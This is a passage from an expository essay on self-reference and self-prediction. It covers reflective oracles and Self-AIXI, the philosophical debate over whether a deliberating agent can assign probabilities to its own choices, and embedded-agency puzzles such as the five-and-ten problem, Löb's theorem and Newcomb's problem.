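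*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* describes a stranger consequence of the weaker rule. G is the earlier sentence, "P assigns G a probability below 1". Under the weaker rule, P(G) is 1, so P gives probability 1 to the statements that P(G) is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. By countable additivity, a standard rule of probability, P must then give probability 1 to all these statements together. Since P also gives probability 1 to G, it gives probability 1 to P(G) being below 1 but above every ordinary fraction less than 1. No ordinary number fits that description, so P gives probability zero to its arithmetic being about the ordinary whole numbers. Dropping countable additivity avoids this result.

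*How to express self-referential probability* takes a rival approach, adapting Saul Kripke's theory of truth and giving some sentences only a range of probabilities, which can be as wide as 0 to 1. This resembles the "undefined" value in a circuit. The problem with leaving truth undefined in a similar way, according to the excerpt on MIRI's page, is that a great many useful self-referential statements would become undefined along with the paradoxes.

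### Oracles that answer at random when there is a tie

The other construction, from *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015), uses programs that can toss coins and put yes-or-no questions to an oracle. Each question has the form "Does program M return 1 with probability greater than p?", where p is a fraction and M may consult the same oracle. If M is certain to halt and return a bit, a reflective oracle always answers yes when the probability is greater than p and no when it is smaller. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

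Suppose M obtains its own code and queries the oracle on whether M returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2. M then returns 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so M returns 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If 1 − q were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Then q would be 1 and M would never return 1.
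- If 1 − q were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Then q would be 0 and M would always return 1.
- If 1 − q is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer as it likes, and q = 1/2 is consistent.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, note that every reflective oracle must answer this question yes with probability exactly 1/2. M asks for a forecast and does the opposite, as Bob does, but it can't refuse at exactly 1/2 because it can't detect the tie. Questions about 0.49 and 0.51 would get a reliable yes and a reliable no, but the answer to a question about 1/2 is a random one.

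To prove that one oracle can handle every program at once, Fallenstein and colleagues start with a complete list of guesses. It contains a probability of returning 1 for every program, in every state it could be in, and a probability of "yes" for every question. They then define the permitted revisions of the list:

1. The probability of "yes" becomes 1 if the program's guessed probability is greater than p, and 0 if it is smaller. If they are equal, it can be anything.
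2. Each program's probability becomes the one implied by its next step. If the next step is a coin toss, this is the average over the two resulting states, weighted by the coin's probabilities. If it is a question to the oracle, the weights are the guessed probabilities of "yes" and "no".

If a list is one of its own permitted revisions, it describes a reflective oracle. The list is infinitely long, so the proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem.

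Reflective oracles also let agents reason about each other. In the game Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, so together they form an inverter, as Wolpert's Alice and Bob did. If both players are programs that choose the better option by consulting a reflective oracle, each shows heads with probability 1/2. More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle.

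The players can now form correct beliefs about each other's probabilities, but neither can predict how the other's coin will land. A game may also have several equilibria, and the players agree on one only because they share an oracle whose answers already determine which one they play. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption, which they find hard to justify for separate people but sensible for an agent predicting itself.

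No ordinary program could be a reflective oracle, because it would provide the kind of total predictor that the diagonal argument rules out. But some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can keep revising its estimates of the oracle's answers so that they approach the correct probabilities, although nobody can tell how close they have come. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts this as a reason to take agents based on such oracles seriously, since it gives them an algorithm that can be stopped at any time and give its best answer so far.

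### Predictors that belong to the world they predict

Several recent papers use these oracles to build idealised agents that can predict themselves. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) starts from Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence of bits by combining a huge class of hypotheses and giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. No algorithm can compute the best predictor for the usual class to arbitrary accuracy, and adding a deterministic oracle recreates the problem at a higher level. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor belongs to the class it predicts. A hypothesis that takes K bits to describe never gives the data more than 2^K times the probability that the predictor gave them, however long the sequence. For a 20-bit hypothesis, the limit is about a million.

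We can apply this bound to a predictor facing a contrary source. At each step, the source queries the oracle about whether the predictor gives 1 a probability above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Whenever the prediction isn't exactly 1/2, the source prints the bit to which the predictor gave the lower probability, and the true hypothesis about the source gains more than a factor of 2. If that hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe, this can happen fewer than 100 times on average. At every other step, the predictor must announce exactly 1/2, the fixed point it has learned, which gives no information about the next bit.

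Kusum's applications are more useful. Suppose every second bit repeats the one before it, and the other bits follow no computable rule. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this pattern, but a normalised version learns it. Kusum compares the reflective predictor with a hypothesis that applies the rule where it holds and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. This hypothesis belongs to the class, so the bound applies, and the predictor must learn the rule even if it cannot predict the other bits.

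*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions together with everything else they will observe. It defines an oracle that answers questions only about the agent's overall predictor, whereas a reflective oracle answers questions about any program. When a program might never halt, a reflective oracle has to divide the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1, and nothing about the program determines how. The new oracle avoids this arbitrary choice, but programs that use it must fix a limit on their questions before producing each bit, and the agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Agents with a reflective oracle can plan without such a limit, and agents with different starting beliefs can share a reflective oracle. Meulemans and colleagues don't know whether their construction has only one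 solution for given starting beliefs.

Wyeth and colleagues apply reflective oracles to Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and others proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI is a variant of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. AIXI plans all its future actions, whereas Self-AIXI predicts its own. For each action available now, Self-AIXI estimates the reward it would get from taking that action and then behaving as its model of itself predicts. It picks the action with the highest estimate.

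Earlier results suggested that Self-AIXI would come to act as well as AIXI. They assumed that the possibilities considered by its self-model included its actual way of choosing, but nobody had constructed a case where this was true. Wyeth and colleagues construct one with a reflective oracle, although another technical condition in those results remains unproved. When Self-AIXI compares its current options, it uses its self-model's probabilities only for later actions, not for the options themselves.

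## Whether a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to its own choice

When Self-AIXI compares its current options, it ignores how likely it is to take each of them. Some philosophers think an agent can't sensibly have an act credence, which is a credence that it will perform an act it is still deliberating about. Isaac Levi gave this view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent doesn't give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all. Wolfgang Spohn defended the strong thesis in 1977, and Levi later defended it too.

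If the strong thesis is true, a deliberating agent has no probability for its own act, not even a wrong one. Inaccuracy is a separate problem. A forecaster can tell an inverter that it will print 1 with probability 0.7, and this forecast is meaningful even though it will be wrong. The thesis would apply even to a diner who will choose red wine whatever anybody predicts, although that diner's response function is constant and has an obvious fixed point. The restriction covers only the choice the diner is making now. The waiter may still think there is a 70 per cent chance of red, the diner may have thought so too at lunchtime, and the diner may now make a forecast about next week's dinner.

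It also covers anything that depends on that choice. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), an attack on the thesis, imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq when his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any credence that she will worry is then also a credence that he will go. Rabinowicz gives a general formula for an act A and an event E whose probability depends on it:

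P(A) = [P(E) − P(E given not-A)] / [P(E given A) − P(E given not-A)].

If a traveller choosing between Iraq and Italy would worry with probability 0.9 if she chose Iraq and 0.1 if she chose Italy, a credence of 0.3 that she will worry implies a credence of (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25 that she will choose Iraq. So if she can't have a credence about which country she will choose, she can't have one about whether she will worry either.

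### Betting on one's own act

Spohn's first argument uses the traditional method of measuring beliefs, which is to offer bets. We can set it out in four steps:

1. A person's credence in a proposition is their fair betting rate for it. If 90 is both the most they would pay for a bet that pays 200 if it rains and the least they would sell it for, their credence in rain is 90/200, or 0.45.
2. A fair betting rate doesn't depend on the size of the bet, at least for moderate sums.
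3. What an agent will pay for a bet on an act it is choosing does depend on the size of the bet, because winning makes the act more attractive.
4. The agent therefore has no fair betting rate for the act, and so no credence in it.

Suppose option A is worth 10 to an agent and option B is worth 8. Somebody offers the agent a bet that pays 5 if it does B. If it buys the bet at price C and does B, it ends up with 8 + 5 − C. If it refuses the bet and does A, it gets 10. It should therefore buy at any price below 3 and then do B, which suggests a betting rate of 3/5 = 0.6. If the bet pays 100, the agent should buy at any price below 98, and the rate is 0.98. If the bet pays 2 or less, it isn't worth buying at any price. The agent has learned nothing about itself from one case to the next, so the rates change because of the stakes and don't measure how likely it thinks it is to do B.

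The agent would sell the bet on B, which pays 5, for any price above 0, since it could then do A and keep the money. But it would pay up to 3 to buy the same bet, so the bet has no fair price.

Rabinowicz objects that the third step requires the agent to be certain that it will do B if it buys the bet. An agent that gave itself only a 90 per cent chance of following through would pay at most 2.7, because on average it would end up with 0.9 × (13 − C) + 0.1 × (10 − C) = 12.7 − C. If the agent is certain because it is sure that it will choose rationally, it is also sure that it won't choose the worse option. Being sure of that contradicts the weak thesis, which follows from the strong thesis Spohn wanted to prove.

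Rabinowicz repairs the argument by dropping the assumption that the agent is certain it would follow through. An agent that thinks it would probably follow through will still become more confident of doing B as soon as somebody offers it the bet, so the offer changes the credence it was supposed to measure. But this argument seems to rule out predicting future choices too, which Levi accepts that people can do, because a bet today on whether someone will go swimming next Friday also gives them a reason to go. One way to avoid this result is to imagine that the bettor forgets the bet at once, which removes the extra reason to swim. That doesn't help if the act and the bet are a single present decision, because the bettor has no time to forget.

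Rabinowicz therefore accepts that deliberating agents have no betting rates for their current options, but he rejects the first step and concludes that people can have credences that don't correspond to betting rates. Hájek supports this with a case that involves no deliberation. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would still be awake at five in the morning. The bet would lower his credence, but that doesn't mean he had no credence before anyone offered it. Likewise, if a bet on an act would change an agent's credence that they will perform it, that doesn't show that they had no credence without the bet.

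Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could reveal an act credence without giving the agent a new motive. The agent agrees to a stake and a price before the other party decides whether the agent must buy or sell the bet, and it has no idea which the other party will choose. Suppose its credence in B is 0.3 and the stake is 10. It would expect to lose 1 if it had to buy at a price of 4 or sell at a price of 2. If it judges offers by their worst expected result, it will agree only at a price of 3, which reveals its credence. Rabinowicz concedes that people are hardly ever this uncertain about which side of a bet they will get, and any hint would give them a motive. Levi's own rule for such choices would reject the offer even at 3. The arrangement illustrates how act credences could be connected to betting, but it is not useful as a practical test.

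The first step of the betting argument isn't arbitrary, since Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace it to Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 defined degrees of belief by the gambles a person would accept. In Ramsey's model, a gamble on a present choice only adds a known reward to one of the options, so it can't reveal any uncertainty about that choice. The strong thesis is therefore true of credences as Ramsey defined them. But Liu and Price show that credences can easily be defined more broadly. If an agent carries a phone that predicts its behaviour from its past purchases and dinner reservations, we can count the phone's probabilities as the agent's own wherever Ramsey's model gives none. The betting argument therefore depends on a definition that its opponents can reject.

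### Rules that exclude nothing

Levi uses bets to argue that act credences would make the principles of rational choice pointless. Suppose again that A is worth 10 and B is worth 8, but the agent can now also bet on A, which gives it four choices: either act, with or without the bet. If the bet has price C and pays 5 if the agent does A, doing A with the bet is worth 15 − C, which is at least as good as the other choices at any price up to 5. The agent's betting rate for A is therefore 1, and if betting rates are credences, the agent is certain that it will do A.

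Levi also holds that if an agent is certain it won't take an option, that option isn't available to it. B is then unavailable, and only A remains. The same reasoning would apply to every decision, so a rule such as "choose the option with the higher expected value" would never exclude anything available. Levi wants the rule to be able to exclude available options, so he gives up act credences.

Rabinowicz replies that willingness to accept a combination doesn't imply willingness to accept each part. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but she won't be willing to accelerate if she doubts that she will change lanes. Similarly, an agent that doubts it will do A shouldn't pay 5 for a bet that can return at most 5.

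Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that such doubts have no place in the example. The agent controls both the act and the bet, so if it chooses to do A with the bet, that is what it will do. An agent that considers the bet separately and wonders whether A will happen is predicting, not deliberating. Levi thinks Rabinowicz relies on this second situation and so supports Levi's thesis. Levi grants that an agent could have credences about its own acts without being incoherent, but says it couldn't use them to calculate the expected values of its options, so they would be a "useless epiphenomenon".

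Levi is right that there is no risk in a combination the agent fully controls, but the price then reflects that control and is no evidence of what the agent expected to do before it decided. Suppose two options, A and B, are tied, each worth 10. An agent offered a bet on A alone could pay the full stake without loss, and the same is true of a bet on B alone. Rabinowicz points out that this would give each act a probability of 1, which is absurd. Levi agrees, and says that no rational agent would pay full price for both bets. But the agent could still pay full price for either one by itself, so these prices can't be probabilities.

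Hájek questions other parts of Levi's argument. Rational agents needn't be certain that they will choose rationally, since their evidence about themselves is rarely that good. Even if they are certain of this, they may not yet have worked out which option is rational. This objection is especially damaging, because an agent that could see the best option immediately would have no need to deliberate. Hájek adds that you can be certain you won't order the white wine and still be able to order it. Yoaav Isaacs and Benjamin Levinstein made a later argument that also bears on Levi's claim. They argued in 2023 that people are imperfectly reliable at identifying their own credences, utilities and available acts. If they are right, even an agent that always follows the correct rule can be unsure what the rule requires.

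### What use an act credence would be

Spohn's second argument is simpler. To find the expected value of an act, an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability given the act, and adds the results. This calculation doesn't use the probability of the act itself. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 8, the agent should do A whether it previously thought the chance of doing A was 10 per cent or 90 per cent. Spohn concluded that models of decision-making shouldn't include probabilities for acts.

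This is a reasonable way to keep a model simple, but it doesn't show that deliberating people have no act credences. Hájek quotes Edward Elliott's comparison with preferences about the weather. In standard decision theory, how much a person would like it to be sunny tomorrow, apart from the consequences of their acts, plays no part in their choice, but nobody infers that they have no such preference.

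Rabinowicz adds that a credence can be useless without being harmful. Suppose that at noon the diner has good evidence for a 70 per cent chance of choosing red. At seven the diner still has that evidence, and starting to deliberate hasn't undermined it, so it is hard to see why the credence should disappear. Rabinowicz reports a similar point by Howard Sobel. If somebody interrupts our deliberation to ask what we think we will do, we often find that we already have an opinion, and Sobel doubted that the question had created it.

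An act credence may even be useful. Rabinowicz suggests that a person with little time could spend less of it on options that look unattractive and are unlikely to be chosen. Spohn replied that decision theory is about something entirely different from deliberation. That may be a good reason to leave act credences out of decision theory, but it also means his argument can't show that they have no role in deliberation.

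Some decision theories include act credences, the probabilities an agent assigns to its own choices. Richard Jeffrey's version defines the probability of a state S given an act A as P(S and A)/P(A), which is undefined if the agent has no P(A). But this is a weak reason to accept act credences, because we can treat conditional probabilities as basic. A diner can think that red wine would give them a 20 per cent chance of a headache without having any view on how likely they are to order it. Hájek, who opposes the crowding-out thesis, prefers this approach, and Levi accepts theories that use it. A stronger reason to accept act credences is that in some theories deliberation consists largely of revising them.

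Hájek discusses a compromise suggested by Huw Price, in which a deliberating agent might have "muted" act credences that have no influence on its decision. Hájek welcomes this as a retreat from the strong thesis, because a muted credence is still a credence. But he wonders what makes it a credence if it doesn't do what credences usually do.

### Asking what to do instead of what one will do

Hájek also objects that, on the strong thesis, credences would disappear and return. The diner has a credence at noon, none while studying the wine list, and one again after ordering. In Bayesian theory, people should change their credences only in response to evidence, but the diner's credence disappears without any. The strong thesis also conflicts with ordinary judgements about likelihood. Suppose someone is choosing between two universities and one raises its offer by $10,000. We would naturally think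 they have become more likely to accept that offer, even though they are still deciding.

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) reply that such gaps are common. Suppose Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learned something new, and she is still working out what it implies. Reporting her credence as 75 per cent would be misleading, but she doesn't have a new one yet. Any thinker that takes time to revise its beliefs will have gaps like this.

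But Marple has new evidence, whereas the diner may have only a wine list they have read many times. Liu and Price recognise that they need to explain what is special about deliberation, so they turn to Richard Moran's work on the "transparency" of one's own mind. If somebody asks whether you believe it is raining, you consider whether it is raining rather than examining your mind for signs of the belief. Moran thinks choices work the same way. When you are deciding, you answer "what am I going to do?" by considering what would be best to do.

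Liu and Price illustrate this with the owner of a bed and breakfast, who asks a guest whether they will have toast today and whether they expect to order it tomorrow. The guest decides about today and makes a prediction about tomorrow. After a week of wrong predictions, the owner sarcastically asks both questions about today. While the guest is still deciding, the second question only repeats the first. This also answers Hájek's point that people have better evidence about their own choices than onlookers do, including slight inclinations that nobody else can detect. Liu and Price agree that people have a special way of knowing what they will do, but they think this knowledge comes from making the decision.

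Transparency explains why a deliberating agent can't settle its choice by studying its own habits, but it doesn't show that the agent loses the credence it had before. Liu and Price allow that an agent may keep a record of its earlier credence, or own a phone that predicts its behaviour, and they think whether to call these the agent's credences is mostly a verbal question. They defend a narrower claim about evidence. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction* (2016), describes the view similarly, as the claim that a deliberating agent can't rationally take into account evidence about what it is likely to do.

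According to PhilArchive, Berislav Marušić and John Schwenkler argued in 2022 that evidence about whether we will do something has a different role when doing it is up to us. Stephen White argued in 2021 that predictions about our own free and intentional behaviour can be relevant to what we ought to do, because imperfect people have to allow for the ways they are likely to go wrong. For example, someone who always puts off long reports has a reason to refuse one today. White is discussing future behaviour, which Levi also allows people to predict. White's argument therefore limits how far the ban on self-prediction can extend, but it doesn't refute the ban for the present choice.

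### Decisions as beliefs that make themselves true

James Joyce, a decision theorist, replied to Levi in 2002 that deliberation requires act credences. He agreed that they don't help to justify an act, but thought they were needed to explain how people come to perform it. In his view, people who regard an act as under their control must believe that deciding to do it would make them do it, and they must also form beliefs about what they will decide. Together, these beliefs give them a credence in the act. Liu and Price point out that the first belief is conditional and doesn't require a view on how likely the decision is, so Joyce's case depends on the second.

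In support of the second claim, Joyce follows Elizabeth Anscombe and David Velleman in holding that beliefs about one's own decisions can be self-fulfilling. Anscombe had distinguished intentions from ordinary beliefs by what a person should do when they don't match the facts. The person should change a mistaken belief, but should try to change the facts to fit an intention. Joyce and Velleman think an intention also includes a belief about what one is going to do, and that having this belief makes it true. Velleman calls the result "epistemic freedom". If believing that you will stay or that you will leave would make you do so, you will have evidence for whichever you believe.

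We can describe this as a response function from the agent's belief about its decision to the decision it makes. The function copies its input, so "I will decide on A" and "I will decide on B" are both fixed points. If partial confidence also makes itself correct, so that a confidence of 0.7 leads to A with probability 0.7, then every number from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. The agent can't use accuracy to choose among them, just as Ismael's oracle had no evidential reason to prefer one reply to another.

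In Joyce's account, the agent's preferences determine which prediction it settles on. Its confidence that it will decide on A rises as A comes to seem better than the alternatives and falls as A comes to seem worse. Deliberation normally ends when the agent is certain what it will decide. A simple formula, which isn't Joyce's, shows how this could work. Suppose the agent prefers A and doubles its odds of deciding on A at each step, so that a confidence of c becomes 2c/(1 + c). Starting from 0.5, its confidence rises to 0.67, 0.8, 0.89 and on towards 1. Both 0 and 1 are fixed points of this process, but the slope is 2 at 0 and 1/2 at 1, so 0 is repelling and 1 is attracting. If the agent preferred B, it would halve the odds at each step, and 0 would be attracting instead.

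If the options are tied, the agent's confidence doesn't change, and something else, such as a coin toss, has to decide. An agent that starts out certain of B stays certain, even if it prefers A, because doubling A's odds of zero still gives zero. In this model, the weak thesis is therefore good advice for the start of deliberation.

Joyce accepts that this process would be wishful thinking if the beliefs weren't self-fulfilling. A gambler who becomes more confident in a horse because they want it to win is making a mistake, since their confidence doesn't make the horse run faster. Joyce also infers that deliberating agents may ignore earlier evidence about what they are likely to do, provided they see the act as depending entirely on their present decision. Liu and Price question this inference with the example of a coin that has "This face has won the toss" written on each side. The sentence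 that lands face up will always be true, but people who bet on the coin shouldn't ignore evidence that it is biased. Liu and Price think transparency explains why deliberating agents may ignore such evidence, because an agent that is deciding is no longer trying to discover what it will do.

They see little real disagreement between Joyce and Levi on this point. Both think that earlier evidence doesn't settle a present choice, but Joyce counts an intention as a kind of belief and Levi doesn't. It is a further question, and not a verbal one, whether changing an agent's belief about its decision, while leaving its preferences alone, would change what it decides. If it would, the response function is a copier and the agent could hold any of several self-fulfilling beliefs. If the agent's preference for A would lead it to A whatever it believed, the function is constant and has only one fixed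 point. The agent's growing confidence would then indicate the coming decision without causing it.

### When a forecast is a reason to act

Joyce agreed with his critics that people shouldn't treat the probability of an act as a reason for or against it. He thought it was always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should" or "I am unlikely to do this, so I should". The formula for expected value seems to support him, since the result doesn't depend on the probability of the act.

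Askell tests this rule in *Does deliberation limit prediction* by supposing that Bob, the rebel, enjoys acting against predictions, including his own. She thinks it isn't fallacious for him to take into account his earlier beliefs about what he will do. For example, suppose A is worth 10 to Bob and B is worth 8, and he also gets up to 6 units of pleasure from surprising himself. If he earlier gave A a probability of p, he gets 6(1 − p) extra for doing A and 6p extra for doing B, so A is worth 16 − 6p in total and B is worth 8 + 6p. If p was 0.9, A is worth 10.6 and B is worth 13.4, so he should do B. If p was 0.2, A is worth 14.8 and B is worth 9.2, so he should do A.

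Joyce could reply that the forecast is a fact about Bob's morning that affects his enjoyment, as the weather might. Liu and Price say something similar about a person who acts to prove their own earlier prediction right. That person's reason is their belief that they made the prediction, not the prediction itself. This protects the rule for a forecast that Bob has already made, but only by narrowing it, since "I thought I was unlikely to do A, so I should do A" is good reasoning for Bob, given what he enjoys.

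The reply doesn't work if Bob's pleasure depends on the credence he has as he acts. His credence in A then affects how much each outcome is worth, so it no longer drops out of the calculation, even though it still isn't one of the weights. If his credence in A is above 2/3, B is better, and realising this gives him a reason to lower it. If it is below 2/3, A is better, and he has a reason to raise it. At exactly 2/3, both acts are worth 12. That credence is accurate if Bob then does A with probability 2/3, but since he is indifferent, his preferences give him no reason to choose with that probability.

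## Agents whose beliefs about their actions make themselves true

An agent that can read its own code might try to prove what each option would lead to and then take the best one. *Embedded Agency* uses the five-and-ten problem to show how this can go wrong. A program must take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and its only goal is to get as much money as it can. It may prove that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing, and so take the five. Taking the five makes the proved statement true, because the program never takes the ten.

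### A proof that makes itself true

The set-up has two programs, the agent and the world, and each can refer to the other's code. The world pays out the value of whichever bill the agent takes. The agent chooses in three steps:

1. It spends a fixed time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5.
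3. Otherwise it takes the 10.

Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0". S is true if the agent takes the 5, even though the 10 is worth more. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so the second half of S is true whenever the agent doesn't take the 10.

Löb's theorem turns this oddity into a proof. It covers any proof system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, and any statement P. If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. We might have expected a system to be able to prove that first statement for every P, as a kind of declaration that its proofs are reliable. According to the theorem, it can do so only for statements that it can prove anyway. The argument runs as follows:

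1. Let L be a sentence that means "if L is provable, then P". Sentences can refer to themselves in this way for much the same reason that programs can obtain their own code.
2. Suppose L is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. Together with L, this gives P, so P is provable too.
3. The system can carry out step 2 itself, which means that it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
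4. We assumed that it also proves "if P is provable, then P is true". Combining the two gives "if L is provable, then P", which is L. So the system has proved L.
5. It can check this proof and conclude that L is provable. Together with L, this gives P.

We can now apply the theorem to the agent, with S in place of P:

1. Suppose S has a proof that the agent's search will reach.
2. The agent finds it. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the 5.
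3. The world pays 5, so the first half of S is true. The agent hasn't taken the 10, so the second half is true as well.
4. All of this follows from the code of the two programs, so the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. If the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof, although nothing in it is false. The agent's mistake is to treat "if I take the 10, I get 0" as a description of what would happen if it took the 10, when the statement is true only because the agent does not take it.

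Either outcome would have been consistent. If the agent finds a proof of S, then S is true. If it finds no such proof and takes the 10, it gets 10 and S is false. Like the copier, the agent has two fixed points, and consistency alone doesn't determine which one to expect. Löb's theorem shows that it is the worse one, in which the agent finds the proof. The earlier program C, by contrast, was an inverter. It looked for a proof about its own output and then printed the opposite bit, so in a sound system its search had to fail.

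Giving the agent more time makes things worse, since a longer search is more likely to reach the spurious proof. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent never takes the 10 and so never sees a result that conflicts with its reasoning.

The agent's design does seem biased toward the 5, because finding a proof can only lead it to take the 5. A less biased agent would look for any proof that links both acts to payoffs and then take the better act. If it tried short proofs first, it would soon find that the 5 pays 5 and the 10 pays 10, and it would take the 10. But spurious proofs can also be short, and according to *Embedded Agency* they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. Suppose the world runs a long calculation before paying out the same amounts. The genuine proof has to work through that calculation, so a spurious proof may now be the shortest.

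### Adding doubt about the act

An agent that uses probabilities has a related problem. Jeffrey's formula for how likely each payoff is, given that the agent takes the 10, divides by the probability that it takes the 10. If the agent already knows that it will take the 5, that probability is zero and the result is undefined. Some uncertainty about the act would prevent this, and it seems easy to supply, because even an agent that knows its code perfectly can't be certain that its hardware will work.

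Hardware faults make the calculation possible, but the answer still isn't sensible. Suppose a robot can go left, which is worth 5, or right, which is worth 10. It is confident that it will go left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits, in which case it will go right and do something disastrous, worth −100. Given that it goes right, the robot has almost certainly been damaged, so it values going right at about −100 and goes left. This estimate is accurate because the robot goes right only when it is damaged, but that is true only because an undamaged robot acts on the estimate and goes left.

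Uncertainty about the situation often fails to help for a similar reason. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still have the usual trouble when it reasons about the case where it does.

A better method is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each option at random some small fraction of the time. An agent that plays many similar games will then sometimes take the 10, receive $10 and learn what the bill is worth. This works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. *Embedded Agency* suggests preventing this by having the agent do something else whenever it is too sure what it will do. This makes it a contrary agent when its confidence is extreme, so it can't be both certain of its action and right.

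An agent can still learn the wrong lesson from exploration when others respond to what the agent is like. Suppose an agent that explores applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer may still hire it if it would steal only as a rare random experiment, so the agent could learn that stealing is profitable. If it then began to steal routinely, the interviewer would see this in the code and wouldn't hire it.

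People don't seem to have this trouble with the two bills. Someone who knows they will take the $10 might imagine taking the $5 and think "I'd have to be blind". This prediction is absurd but harmless, because they take the $10 anyway. A formal agent can have an equally absurd belief about taking the $10, and that belief stops it from taking it.

### Leaving the output unknown

Another approach lets the agent compare its options before it knows which one it will take. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) does this by treating a decision as the output of a calculation that hasn't finished.

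His illustration uses two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor, and somebody reliable has told you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, but you haven't done the sum. You might reasonably give each answer a probability of 50 per cent. Yet you wouldn't pay 10 cents for a bet that wins $100 if the calculators show different answers. No signal can pass between them in time, and you already know their complete physical state, so you are uncertain about the result of one calculation, which will appear in two places, rather than about anything physical.

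Yudkowsky applies this to Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb. A player can take an opaque box B, or take both B and a transparent box A that holds $1,000. A predictor with a perfect record has already put $1 million in B if it expected the player to take only B, and has left B empty otherwise. In Yudkowsky's version, the player is Andy, a human mind running on a computer. The predictor copies Andy, runs the copy in an identical room, and fills B or leaves it empty based on the copy's choice.

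The prediction is sealed, so Andy can't set out to defy it. Under causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by its physical effects, he should take both boxes, because nothing he does now can change what is in B. Yudkowsky objects that anyone who reasons "even if I took only B, it would still be empty" is imagining the same calculation giving different answers in two places. Under his theory, Andy instead considers what would follow if the calculation itself had one output or the other. If the output is "only B", the copy also chose only B and Andy gets $1 million. If it is "both", the copy chose both and Andy gets $1,000. Andy should therefore take only B.

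Yudkowsky acknowledges that this reasoning is odd, because Andy's program is deterministic and only one of its outputs is possible. When Andy considers the other, he is imagining something as impossible as 678 × 987 having a different answer. Yudkowsky thinks this is acceptable as long as Andy doesn't know which output is impossible. Andy may have a good guess, but he doesn't know his decision as a logical fact if he admits even the smallest chance that further thought will change it.

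People who follow causal decision theory can lose money if they don't know what they will decide. Suppose the predictor has filled B for 63 of the last 100 players, and a causal reasoner concludes that B is 63 per cent likely to be full whatever they do. Yudkowsky adds a third button, which takes both boxes and places a $100 bet that returns $500 if B is full. To the causal reasoner, the bet seems to be worth 0.63 × 500 − 100 = $215 on average. But the predictor leaves B empty for people who take both boxes, so anyone who presses the button loses the $100 bet. The causal reasoner needs to predict their own choice before making it to avoid this loss. Andy doesn't need to, because he works out the contents of B separately for each choice he considers.

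An agent can fail the five-and-ten problem even if it starts deliberating without knowing what it will do. The agent that searches for proofs starts this way, but it finds the spurious proof during its search and takes the 5 as a result. A remedy along Yudkowsky's lines has to control what the agent can infer when it supposes that it takes the 10, and his paper doesn't provide a general way to do this. It describes the procedure in words and postpones a formal algorithm. It also doesn't specify how to assign probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations, beyond suggesting that for the moment we could ask a mathematician.

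Standard probability theory makes this gap hard to fill. It gives probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what an agent knows, so an agent that knows its own code and inputs also knows what it will do. Modeling an agent that doesn't know its own output therefore requires a theory of uncertainty for agents that haven't worked out everything their knowledge implies.

### What would be true if an impossible thing happened

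Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented in 2017, keeps the central idea of the earlier theory: an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Soares and Benja Fallenstein had already discussed the main obstacle in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). A deterministic program has to consider what would happen if it returned an output that logic rules out, and there is no agreed account of what that supposition means.

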